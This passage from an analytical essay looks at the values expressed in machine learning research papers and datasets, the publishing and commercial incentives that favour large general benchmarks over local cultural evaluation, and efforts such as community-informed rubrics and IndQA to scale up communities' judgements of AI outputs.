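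They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, so that they would not overlook these, and added new labels as they read. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences for up to 75 values, combined some labels that overlapped, and reported 59 values. These were the most common:

| Value | Share of papers | Labels combined under it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96% | Performance, accuracy, state-of-the-art results |
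| Generalisation | 89% | Generalisation, similar results on training and test data, flexibility |
| Building on past work | 88% | Building on classic work, building on recent work |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% | None |
| Efficiency | 84% | Efficiency and seven narrower labels, such as speed, low cost and needing fewer human labels |
| Novelty | 77% | None |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any societal need that the work might serve, and only 4% argued rigorously for a connection to one. Two papers mentioned possible harms, and one of those discussed them.

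Some of this is less damning than it sounds, because some of the papers do not depict people and so have no local context to neglect. One offers a faster way to project a vector onto a geometrical shape, and others prove theorems about neural networks. The papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video are harder to excuse, and they do not mention harms either.

Birhane and colleagues also found that researchers consistently measured performance by averaging correctness over individual predictions, with equal weight for each. They found no discussion of alternatives in any of the papers. In the invented example of the pictures of Indian women, a similar unexamined choice of weights hid the fall in Kashmiri approval to 5%. The researchers also assumed that each example had one true label, as ImageNet's curators did.

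### What the papers mean by generalisation

According to Birhane and colleagues, researchers say a model generalises when it performs well on a range of samples, datasets, domains, tasks or applications. The study prints ten randomly chosen sentences about generalisation. Roughly four are about results on new data, and six are about using a method on several tasks, datasets or kinds of problem. None is about whether a finding holds for people in other places, which is what a social scientist would mean by generalisation.

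Generalisation in the narrow sense of doing well on new data hardly competes with context, because a model that has merely memorised its training pictures is also useless in a particular setting such as Lahore. The annotators also gave the label to sentences in which writers admitted they had not dealt with generalisation, such as one explaining that their paper "does not address the test loss". Such an admission implies that generalisation matters, but that is far from claiming that one model will suit everybody.

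Birhane and colleagues call generalisation socially loaded for three reasons. Researchers decide which datasets and tasks count as proof that a model generalises, and they rarely justify the choice. Prizing generalisation also encourages institutions to collect data from many areas of life and sort it into one set of categories, when a particular setting might need a different technology or none. Finally, a model that generalises treats new cases like old ones, which can repeat past injustices. Acting on the model's predictions can also help make them come true.

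The annotations best support the point about datasets, because anyone can check whether a paper explains its choice of dataset. The other two points are arguments about consequences, partly borrowed from earlier critics, and reading papers cannot show what happened when people used the models. Machine learning researchers also know that new data may differ from old, which is why they work on domain adaptation, though Selbst and colleagues find that approach too narrow.

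Prizing generalisation can also help the people whom a model serves badly. *DIG In* found a gap between pictures of African and European objects. That gap is a failure to generalise, so a developer who prizes generalisation has a reason to close it. Generalisation starts to conflict with context when the developer assumes that the same answer should be right in every region.

### Scale and efficiency

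The annotators had separate labels for "large scale" and "scales up", but neither is among the six most common values. Scale appears mostly as part of efficiency. A more efficient method lets people do the same work with fewer resources, or more work with the same resources, and Birhane and colleagues found that researchers usually meant the second. One randomly chosen sentence about efficiency praises a system that "scales to thousands of machines". None of the papers offered evidence that efficiency could help communities with few resources, or reduce the use of hardware, data or energy. The study compares this with Jevons paradox, the observation that people who use a resource more efficiently often use more of it.

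Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency, or about 13 papers, also valued using few resources. This figure probably understates how many researchers cared about saving resources. Saving memory, energy and money each had its own label under efficiency, so researchers could praise a method for using less memory without their paper being labelled "requires few resources". That label is also an imperfect sign that researchers valued using few resources, since one sentence that received it complains that doing so tends to give "less compelling results".

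Label efficiency, which means getting good results from fewer human judgements, is the most important kind of efficiency for cultural evaluation. It is a sensible aim when people are labelling handwritten digits, because nearly everyone reads a clear 7 as a 7. The organisers of the South Asian workshops, however, wanted to collect participants' judgements and the reasons for them. Using fewer people there saves money too, but may leave out the one participant who notices that the pictures show no post offices.

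### How reliable are the shares?

Two annotators read 40% of the papers independently. They agreed 87% of the time about values, but their kappa on the values in each paper was only 0.45. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. In its simplest form it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose that each annotator marks a value as present in 10% of cases, at random. They will agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of cases without reading anything. If they actually agree in 90% of cases, kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. Birhane and colleagues used a more complicated version that allows several labels per paper, but the reason for the gap is the same: most values are absent from most papers, so it's easy to agree that they are absent.

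The list of values for any one paper is therefore not very reliable. Totals over 100 papers should be more reliable, as long as the annotators did not all make the same mistakes. The annotators largely agreed on how the values ranked by frequency, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

Combining labels also raises the shares. If three labels each appeared independently in half the papers, $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of papers would have at least one of them. An earlier version of the study, in Birhane's doctoral thesis, reported 67 values instead of 59 and put generalisation third, behind building on past work. In the published version, generalisation is ahead by one paper. So the exact ranking doesn't mean much, but grouping the labels differently would hardly close the gap between generalisation at 89% and justice at zero.

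A more important limitation is that Birhane and colleagues studied only highly cited papers, which they chose because these both reflect and shape what the field values. But a method that works on many tasks will attract citations from people working on all of them, so the most cited papers probably include an unusual number of general methods. Without a comparison group of little-cited papers, the study cannot show how much more often influential papers praise generalisation than others do, or whether praising it helps a paper to become influential.

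Birhane and colleagues made a rough check on a wider sample by training simple classifiers on their annotations and running them on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The values came out in broadly the same order, but most of the classifiers were poor, and the researchers warn readers not to rely on them. The classifiers for performance were better, and their results suggest that praise for performance had gradually become more common at NeurIPS since 1987, so the present emphasis may not be a permanent feature of the field.

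Researchers may also write "our method generalises" out of conviction, from habit or to please a reviewer, so the phrase doesn't prove their motive. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the papers reveal what writers believe their community values most. That is close to the evidence Qadri and colleagues need, because they make a claim about what computing rewards, and writers who want to publish have good reason to learn what reviewers like. Birhane and colleagues don't show whether the writers were right about the reviewers.

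### The values behind image datasets

Researchers make some choices about context when they build datasets, before anyone writes a paper about a model. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) studied 114 publications from 1994 to 2020 that introduced computer vision datasets. They concluded that the makers valued universality at the expense of contextuality, wanting data to represent the visual world in general and paying less attention to the particular places, people and purposes behind the images.

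They describe three similar trade-offs. Dataset makers preferred efficiency to care, meaning slower, more considerate work with data and people, and impartiality to positionality, the idea that a person's background affects how they see and label things. Dataset makers also gave more credit to building models than to preparing data. These preferences fit the way many evaluators collect labels. Someone who believes in impartial labelling will treat a disagreement between two annotators as noise, while someone who believes in positionality will want to know who the annotators are.

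Scheuerman and colleagues compare universality with context directly, which Birhane and colleagues do not. But the comparison is their interpretation of the documents, and they did not formally measure how much the people coding them agreed. They also found datasets that did not fit the pattern. Documentation is an imperfect record of what people care about, because a dataset's makers may have thought hard about where the images came from and then cut the explanation to fit a page limit.

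Other work on datasets agrees with them. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a critical history of ImageNet, identifies three themes in the texts around it: accumulating more data, constructing meaning by computation, and making some of the labour invisible. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, describes a culture that values ever larger data and higher benchmark scores. But Denton and Hanna co-wrote both, so they aren't independent confirmation. Hanna also co-wrote *Against Scale*. A small group of critics has produced much of this literature, and researchers sympathetic to large datasets have not done a comparable study of their field's values.

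### Have the values changed since 2019?

The papers that Birhane and colleagues read predate ChatGPT and nearly all cultural benchmarks. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating that work in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, listed words and phrases that signal each value, and searched for them in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. The lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 means finding every instance with no false alarms.

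Computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while those in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Writers often implied generalisability without naming it, for example by saying that a method "works in a variety of tasks". In the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade, perhaps because researchers had learned to advertise their work more clearly. Jiang and colleagues confirm that AI researchers stress generalisability, using a far larger sample that wasn't chosen for influence. But their list of values doesn't include context. The closest entries are fairness and ethics, and implications for society. Writers also have the least room to discuss limits in an abstract.

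Nauta, Karimi and Jaramillo (2025) studied whether researchers' social backgrounds are linked to the values in their papers. They tried to extend the original annotations to every paper from the same conferences and years by assuming that papers with similar reference lists would share values. Manual checks showed that this was unreliable, so the method cannot replace reading the papers.

Studies covering 2023 onwards address narrower questions, and two of them concern language technology. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026) examines how researchers justify work on multilingual systems and on languages with little digital text. It finds that 98% of the papers aimed to advance knowledge, 55% to serve communities and 48% to fight inequality. These researchers mention society far more often than those in the older sample, as one would expect of people who study neglected languages. However, the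 study classes 14% of the papers as vague about whom they serve or how.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) covers how researchers evaluate programs that write text. The table shows how many different criteria, such as fluency, they used at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

| ACL conference | Papers on text generation | Criteria for human judges | Criteria for model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
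| 2020 | 297 | 227 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,096 | 1,050 | 918 |

Researchers still use human judges, but they have added model judges, which are easy to run at scale. In five years, the number of different criteria for model judges rose from zero to nearly the number for human judges. These counts leave out how often researchers used each criterion, so they don't show which kind of judge they relied on more.

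Conferences have changed too, though new rules can affect what researchers write without affecting what they think is important. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, started in 2018. NeurIPS required a statement of broader impacts in 2020, after the last of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist and opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, with its own reviewing criteria. BLEnD, which appeared in that track in 2024, answers the checklist's question about pay but doesn't give the wages.

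*Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025) compared how researchers, patents, the media and policy documents cite language research from 1979 to 2024. Work on language modelling was the most influential both inside and outside the field. Work on ethics, bias and fairness received notable attention in policy documents but much less from other researchers.

Cultural evaluation has nevertheless grown quickly, and it would be hard to say now that researchers ignore culture. But nearly all the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues reviewed score models against a majority answer, so researchers who took up culture mostly kept the kind of test they already had. Some may believe that a large test with one answer per question is the best way to measure culture. Others may have chosen what they could build, publish and compare with earlier work. Studies of what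 researchers praise can't distinguish these groups.

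## Which incentives keep evaluation large and general?

A researcher who thinks a workshop in Lahore would be more informative than a benchmark may still build the benchmark, because of what reviewers accept, employers pay for and other people can reuse. The evidence is much better for some of these pressures than for others. Some reasons for large tests would remain even without such incentives.

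### Publishing

A reviewer can see in a minute whether a method beat the previous best score on a familiar benchmark (a state-of-the-art result). Judging a study of how 37 people reacted to some pictures takes longer and requires some knowledge of interviewing and perhaps of Pakistan. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a reason to expect reviewers to favour the quicker check, because publications bring prestige, jobs and resources, while careful reviewing takes a lot of time and brings little reward.

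The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how rewarding a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the idea to science. In a simple version, a researcher spends $t_1$ hours raising a benchmark score and $t_2$ hours finding out what people make of the output. The career payoff is

$$b_1 t_1 + b_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

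where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the rewards per hour and $C$ is the cost of working that many hours in total. An hour costs the same either way, so the researcher does best by spending all of them on the task with the larger reward, even if the difference is tiny. Real researchers also care about their subject, which works like a bonus on $t_2$, so few would go that far.

Several sources report that researchers are rewarded for state-of-the-art results. Birhane and colleagues note that some reviewers treat such results as necessary. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the sociologists Koch and Peterson, who argue that when only such results lead to prestigious publications, small improvements to proven methods become the safest choice. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff cites a 1992 complaint by the editor of the journal *Machine Learning* that researchers were measuring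 accuracy on standard datasets without regard to any larger task.

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight junior computer scientists, recruited mostly through one Canadian university. The three who worked on language technology felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while the two in human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and the two in systems and privacy did not. Such a small sample can only hint at where the pressure lies, but it suggests that Qadri and colleagues' claim about "computing" is too broad, and that the pressure may be strongest in the field that makes most of the text benchmarks of culture.

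There is less evidence that reviewers dismiss local studies as narrow. In January 2025, a small working group at a seminar on culture and generative AI at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany discussed which contributions the field would recognise professionally. Biega and colleagues report that the group's social scientists agreed that computer scientists often misunderstand or misuse qualitative methods. Qadri helped to organise the seminar and write its report, so this is not independent support for the case for thick evaluation. Acceptance rates for local studies and benchmark papers at the same conference would be better evidence, but neither the seminar nor the interviews provide them.

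### Reusing and ranking

Once a benchmark is well known, a researcher gains credibility by competing on it, which makes it better known still. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers crowd onto the same datasets, using records of 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from a public catalogue. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$ out of $n$ datasets,

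$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j} x_j}$$

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was within each task using the Gini coefficient, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small numbers of datasets, where $n$ is the number of datasets. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with five datasets, used 60, 18, 10, 7 and 5 times, scores about 0.6, which was the median in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though less in language research.

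Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the recorded uses. Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose, while others used collections such as ImageNet, which was built for object recognition.

Koch and colleagues say there are good reasons for some of this concentration. A community has to use a benchmark repeatedly to find out whether it is any good, and only a few institutions can obtain certain kinds of data, such as medical records. The Gini coefficient therefore cannot measure how much of it comes from chasing credibility.

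*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines why researchers adopt some tests and not others, using citations as a rough measure of adoption for 31 language model safety benchmarks. Benchmarks with prominent authors or code that ran without changes had more citations, but those that met professional coding standards did not have significantly more. These are correlations, and safety researchers may choose differently from people who study culture. Still, a workshop method is at a disadvantage if researchers prefer tests they can download and run.

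Companies have an incentive to use shared tests because they publish a table of scores with each new model. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks from five model reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. It treats a benchmark that several developers chose independently as important evidence of capability. A cultural study by one company in one country could not meet that standard. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), independent checks of these scores arrive weeks to months after release, so early customers must rely largely on the companies' tables.

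Public rankings can favour general tests even when people do the judging. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month or so before releasing Llama 4.

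Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If each score is the true value plus normally distributed random error, the best score among 27 equally good versions is on average about two standard deviations of that error too high. In practice some versions really are better, so only part of the gain is luck.

The companies with the most contests also collected the most data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on a mix in which 70% of the data came from the Arena, its win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, as they acknowledge. They also think some of the problems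 built up gradually through concessions to large companies.

This is good evidence that companies adapt their models to a ranking that matters to them, but only indirect evidence about culture, because the study did not examine where the voters lived or what they knew. A developer who trains on Arena votes learns what the site's users like, and a single ranking can hide differences between groups of users, as the pooled score hid the Kashmiri raters. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend that such sites disclose who their voters are.

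### The low status of data work

Careful work on datasets earns researchers less credit than new algorithms do, according to Koch and colleagues. The title of a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues quotes a practitioner as saying that everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work. Cultural evaluation needs a great deal of data work, such as finding local partners, translating recordings and agreeing on what a question means.

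Costs also favour large datasets. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, note that making a dataset larger is relatively cheap but filtering out harmful material is expensive. Someone who will get little credit either way has a reason to enlarge a dataset rather than filter it. A new dataset also has to compete with established ones. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic computing (hardware and software modelled on the brain), found that the median paper cites one dataset.

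Koch and colleagues welcomed the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks as a reward for this kind of work, but the track favours work that produces something others can reuse. The South Asian workshops produced transcripts and five dimensions, which are harder to reuse than an answer key.

Critics of the field have made most of these observations. Denton and Hanna, who wrote much of the earlier work on dataset values, also co-wrote the study by Koch and colleagues. The status gap is plausible and several groups have described it, but nobody cited here has measured it, for example by comparing the careers of people who build datasets and people who build models.

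### Selling one model everywhere

A company that sells one model in a hundred countries can spread the cost of a general test over all its customers, while a study in Sri Lanka mainly benefits the company's customers there. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted 257 models on sale in August 2026, two of them built in India. American and Chinese models handled almost all of India's AI work, so the companies serving most Indian users have many other markets to consider.

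Frequent releases add to the pressure, since a study like STELA would still be running when the next model came out. The way companies buy human judgement adds to it too. Online platforms supply workers who can follow the same instructions on any project, which suits a fixed rating scale much better than a four-hour discussion. Platforms also have more workers in some countries than in others. BLEnD found enough people on Prolific for only half of its places, so the cheapest test covers the places where workers are easiest to recruit.

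Participants at Dagstuhl also raised the commercial problem. They wanted communities, companies and academics to design systems together, but left open how to sustain this under market pressure when computer scientists have few real connections with community groups. Commercial pressure plausibly discourages cultural evaluation, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The best evidence would be company records of cultural studies that managers shortened or cancelled, which companies have little reason to publish.

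### Who employs the researchers

Companies' interests may also reach academic research through jobs and funding. Birhane and colleagues coded the values in the 100 influential papers and also recorded the papers' affiliations and funding. They counted company ties in two ways, which produced figures that are easy to confuse.

| Share of the influential papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author affiliated with a company | 24% | 55% |
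| At least one author affiliated with a big technology company | 13% | 47% |
| Any company tie, through an author or funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any tie to a big technology company | 21% | 66% |

Highly cited papers are especially likely to have company authors. In an earlier automated count cited by Birhane and colleagues, 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019 had company authors.

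Birhane and colleagues say that this growth is consistent with values such as efficiency and scale, which suit large technology companies. But judging by their own figures, researchers seem to have valued generalisation before companies became so prominent. If about half of the 100 papers date from 2008/09, roughly 27 of those had no company tie even by the wider count. Only 11 papers in the whole sample did not mention generalisation as a value, so at least 16 of those 27 did. Company money cannot be the only reason researchers value generalisation, though it may strengthen that value or help particular papers become influential.

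Owners can also influence what researchers study by paying for the data. Koch and colleagues found that corporations, the American military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight most used face recognition datasets. But employees do not always share their employers' presumed interests. For example, four Google researchers wrote the paper that argues for thick evaluation.

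### Rules and procurement

Regulators have reason to ask for repeatable tests, because a company could challenge a ruling if a second tester got a different result. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools. The duty covers large-scale risks to the public, and a company could meet it without testing how its model depicts different cultures.

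Participants at Dagstuhl complained that work across disciplines on culture was harder because no regulatory frameworks held companies and universities accountable for it. The evidence that rules keep cultural evaluation thin is therefore weak, and a rule requiring consultation with communities would encourage richer evaluation.

Buyers can create a similar demand. In August 2026, AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched the evaluation platform Voice of India. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that the platform covers accents, dialects, legal reasoning and cultural appropriateness, and is meant to help organisations decide which systems to use. Its makers want tests specific to India, but buyers choosing between suppliers still need comparable results.

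### Incentives to pay attention to culture

Commercial incentives do not always work against local evaluation. In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a test of knowledge and reasoning about Indian culture. For the test, 261 experts from across India wrote and reviewed 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on subjects from food to law. The experts included a Telugu screenwriter, a Kannada dictionary editor and a chess grandmaster.

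OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) gives two reasons for the test. Existing multilingual tests had become too easy for the best models and relied on translation or multiple-choice questions. India was also "an obvious starting point", with about a billion people who do not use English as their primary language, and was ChatGPT's second largest market. Hussain (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches IndQA to test AI on Indian languages* that an OpenAI executive also gave market size as a reason.

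The experts wrote an ideal answer to each question and a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. A model judge then decides which criteria an answer meets, so the score for one answer is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. This allows for much more cultural detail than a multiple-choice question. But the experts' reasoning goes into the criteria once, and nobody discusses the new model's answers with them. OpenAI found a way to pay for local knowledge once and reuse it with every release.

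OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it makes those earlier models look worse than they would on an unfiltered set, and so probably exaggerates progress since then. OpenAI warns that the filter may also disadvantage its own models relative to other companies' models. It adds that scores in different languages are not comparable, because the questions differ.

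IBM has also used cultural tests to promote its models. *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* advertises that IBM's Granite 4.0 models beat comparable models on several Indian-language benchmarks, including a version of one that IBM's own researchers made. Demand from a large market like India can thus lead companies to compete on Indian benchmarks without changing the kind of test they use.

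State programmes also create demand for general tests. In November 2026, India's government-backed IndiaAI Mission released three models. According to Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026), one of them, EKA-1, covers all 22 of the country's scheduled languages, but its stated focus includes mathematics, coding and reasoning. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models do best on two older general tests, MMLU and MATH-500, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped reporting. Even a developer that exists to serve one country has a reason to use the same general tests as everyone else if it wants people to take its model seriously.

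Cultural failures can also embarrass companies, and rivals have a reason to publicise them. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *With Laya, Sol, Articul8 puts language scholars at heart of heritage AI* reported a claim by Subramaniyan, of the company Articul8, that ChatGPT, Claude and other general models had come to agree with an incorrect interpretation when someone suggested it. Articul8 was promoting its own Sanskrit and Tamil models, built with language scholars. A company can often respond to such a story by fixing one failure, which costs much less than developing a new kind of evaluation. At Dagstuhl, the historian Molly Wright Steenson described how industries manage ethics crises in cycles, which suggests that the effect of bad publicity may not last.

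### Good reasons for large tests

People need comparable results, and research on models that analyse satellite images often lacks them. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers on these models and found 401 different benchmarks. More than a third of the papers that reported tests used none of the ten most common benchmarks. Reported scores differed even for the same model on the same benchmark. For mapping cashew plantations, the model CROMA scored 30.1 out of 100 in one paper and 62.2 in another, and readers could not tell from the papers how differences in method had affected the scores.

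Only 47 of the 252 results that at least two papers reported differed by five points or more, and the median gap was 0.1. Still, a government that wants to map crops cannot use this literature to choose a model. Corley and colleagues propose a shared set of tests that everyone runs with the same software, but they accept that a reproducible evaluation can still be the wrong one for a particular use.

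Cultural evaluation could have the same problem if every community designed its own tests. A person in Colombo would learn whether people there liked one model's pictures, but not whether another model's were better.

Reproducibility is a related benefit, since other researchers can rerun a test and catch mistakes or dishonesty. But benchmarks are often hard to rerun. Chu and colleagues spent more than 220 hours trying to run the safety benchmarks' code, and only 39% of the repositories worked without changes. A well-documented workshop might be easier to check than a badly maintained benchmark, although nobody could repeat the workshop exactly.

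Statistical power is the ability to detect a real difference. If about half of 37 randomly chosen people approve of a picture, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the sample is too small to reliably distinguish a model that 50% of people like from one that 60% like. For a score of 50% on 2,278 independent questions, the margin is about two points.

Small groups are much better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of a community would notice a particular fault in a picture. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent participants notices it is

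$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 10% of a community would notice a fault, 37 participants from that community have a 98% chance of finding it. The scientific case for large samples is therefore weak when a developer does not yet know what is wrong with a model, though it is strong when the developer has to choose between two similar ones.

Scale also helps with coverage and access. Wealthy institutions can pay for a dataset once and let everyone use it, which Koch and colleagues count as an advantage of benchmarks. A small university can run BLEnD on a new model, but it could hardly hold workshops in 16 places. This access counts in favour of large public tests even for critics who worry about the power of large institutions, although paying for the tests also lets those institutions decide what they contain.

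### Telling an incentive from a good reason

People may reward large tests because the tests are useful, so the existence of a reward does not show that people give it for a bad reason. Researchers could separate usefulness from reward by looking at what people do when there is no reward. Seven of the eight people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed chose models for their own work mainly on their peers' recommendations. They distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, which suggests that they found rankings somewhat useful, but less useful than their prominence in papers implies.

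An experiment with reviewers would be more convincing. Conference organisers could send some reviewers a study of one community's judgements, and others the same study with an added table of benchmark scores irrelevant to its conclusions. If the table raised the reviewers' marks, they would be rewarding benchmarks out of habit. If reviewers marked down only studies that claimed more than their evidence supported, the lower marks would be justified.

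The tests that companies leave out could also be evidence, but they are hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* points out that a developer may drop a test because it has become too easy, to save money or for strategic reasons. Several leading models now score above 90 on MMLU, so dropping it makes scientific sense. Dropping tests only after a rival overtook them would look more like strategy.

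The most useful evidence would come from evaluating the same models with both a large test and ratings from the communities concerned. If the rankings were similar, developers would have a good reason to prefer the cheaper method. If the rankings differed and developers kept using the large test to make decisions about those communities, incentives would be the more likely explanation for their choice. The disability organisations' ratings show that the two methods can differ, but that study compared scores for individual images and did not rank competing models.

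### Would different rewards be enough?

Koch and colleagues think rewarding people for building datasets "may not be enough", because a few rich institutions make most of the datasets that others use. They also want substantial funding for people at poorer institutions. At Dagstuhl, Naveen Bagalkot, a researcher at the Manipal Academy of Higher Education in Bangalore, likewise called for new ways of funding work across disciplines.

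Most of the cultural benchmarks that Wu and colleagues reviewed appeared after NeurIPS opened its track for datasets, and nearly all of them score models against a majority answer. The track may have had little to do with the recent growth in these benchmarks, but the growth shows that interest in culture and credit for data work can both increase while benchmarks keep the same thin format.

If the few researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed are typical, people in human–computer interaction may already be able to publish thick studies without a state-of-the-art score. Getting model developers to use the results is harder. Better rewards for authors would do little to change that unless developers also had a reason to wait for a community's judgement before releasing a model, and a way to act on it.

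## Can communities' judgements be built into evaluations that run at scale?

If researchers could collect a community's judgements once and have software apply them to every new model, developers would not have to wait for the community before each release. Several research groups have tried this. In the earlier cost formula, this approach would bring $\rho$, the share of the work that organisers repeat for every release, close to zero. It is only worth doing if the software judges new pictures roughly as the community would have.

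### From an idea to a number

Most of these groups follow a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. They thought that political scientists paid too little attention to whether their numbers reflected the concepts they claimed to measure. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) applies the framework to AI. It has four levels, which an invented test for stereotyped pictures of Pakistani men can illustrate:

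1. The background concept is everything people mean by "stereotyped".
2. The systematised concept is a precise definition. A group in Lahore might decide that a set of pictures is stereotyped if it makes beards look compulsory.
3. The instrument is a scoring procedure, such as counting the bearded men in 100 pictures.
4. The measurements are the results, such as 97 out of 100.

Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine learning researchers seem to jump straight from a vague concept to an instrument for measuring it. Someone who measures stereotyping by counting beards, for example, has already decided what a stereotype is, without giving anyone a chance to object. *Position* (2025), a later version of the same argument, separates debates about what to measure from debates about how to measure it.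 Communities can contribute to the first kind of debate, which requires no knowledge of programming.

*A Shared Standard* also offers a template for stating a measurement as the amount of a concept in certain instances from a certain population, such as how common stereotyping is in a search chatbot's answers to its current American users. Researchers who use the template must state where the outputs came from, but not who judges them. If Kashmiris and other Indians disagree about what counts as diverse, the researchers have to address the disagreement when they define diversity.

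### Following a braille notetaker through the steps

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* tried this with ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine residents of Tamil Nadu and eight of Kerala. Each group judged pictures of two objects from its own culture:

- The British participants judged guide canes and braille notetakers.
- The Tamil participants judged the *mridangam*, a drum, and *pallanguzhi*, a board game.
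- The Kerala participants judged the *kasavu* saree and the *chundan vallam*, a racing boat.

The British participants received £75 for up to 90 minutes, and the Indian participants 500 rupees (less than £5) for two hours.

A braille notetaker is an electronic device with keys for writing and raised dots for reading by touch. Six of the British participants discussed it, each with a sighted partner of their choice. The facilitator went through up to ten pictures, some generated and some real, and read out a description of each. Participants said whether a media company could show each picture to the public, and why. They then listed what a good picture must include.

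The researchers turned these answers into nine yes-or-no criteria under two themes, and a picture passes only if it meets all nine. The first theme is that a blind person must be able to use the device. It has to look like a thin rectangular box, and its braille must be raised, not displayed on a screen, with the dots in cells of two columns and three or four rows. The second theme is that nobody should mistake the device for something used mainly by sighted people, so a picture fails if it shows a laptop, a calculator or a pen and paper.

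The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a rubric for the same device. One of its five criteria required "a screen or output display for visual feedback". Many notetakers have no screen, because a blind user could not read it. GPT-4o's rubric for a guide cane required a red band, but workshop participants said that red tape often means the user is both deaf and blind. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circular patch on each head, which gives the drum its tone. GPT-4o did better on the saree, where its main mistake was allowing silk as well as cotton.

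Next, the researchers generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image generators. The researcher who had run the workshops applied the community rubrics by hand, and GPT-4o applied them as a model judge. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the others, give the agreement with the researcher that a judge would reach by rejecting every picture, and kappa.

| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything | Kappa |
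|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| *Pallanguzhi* board | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| *Mridangam* drum | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| *Kasavu* saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| *Chundan vallam* boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0.00 |

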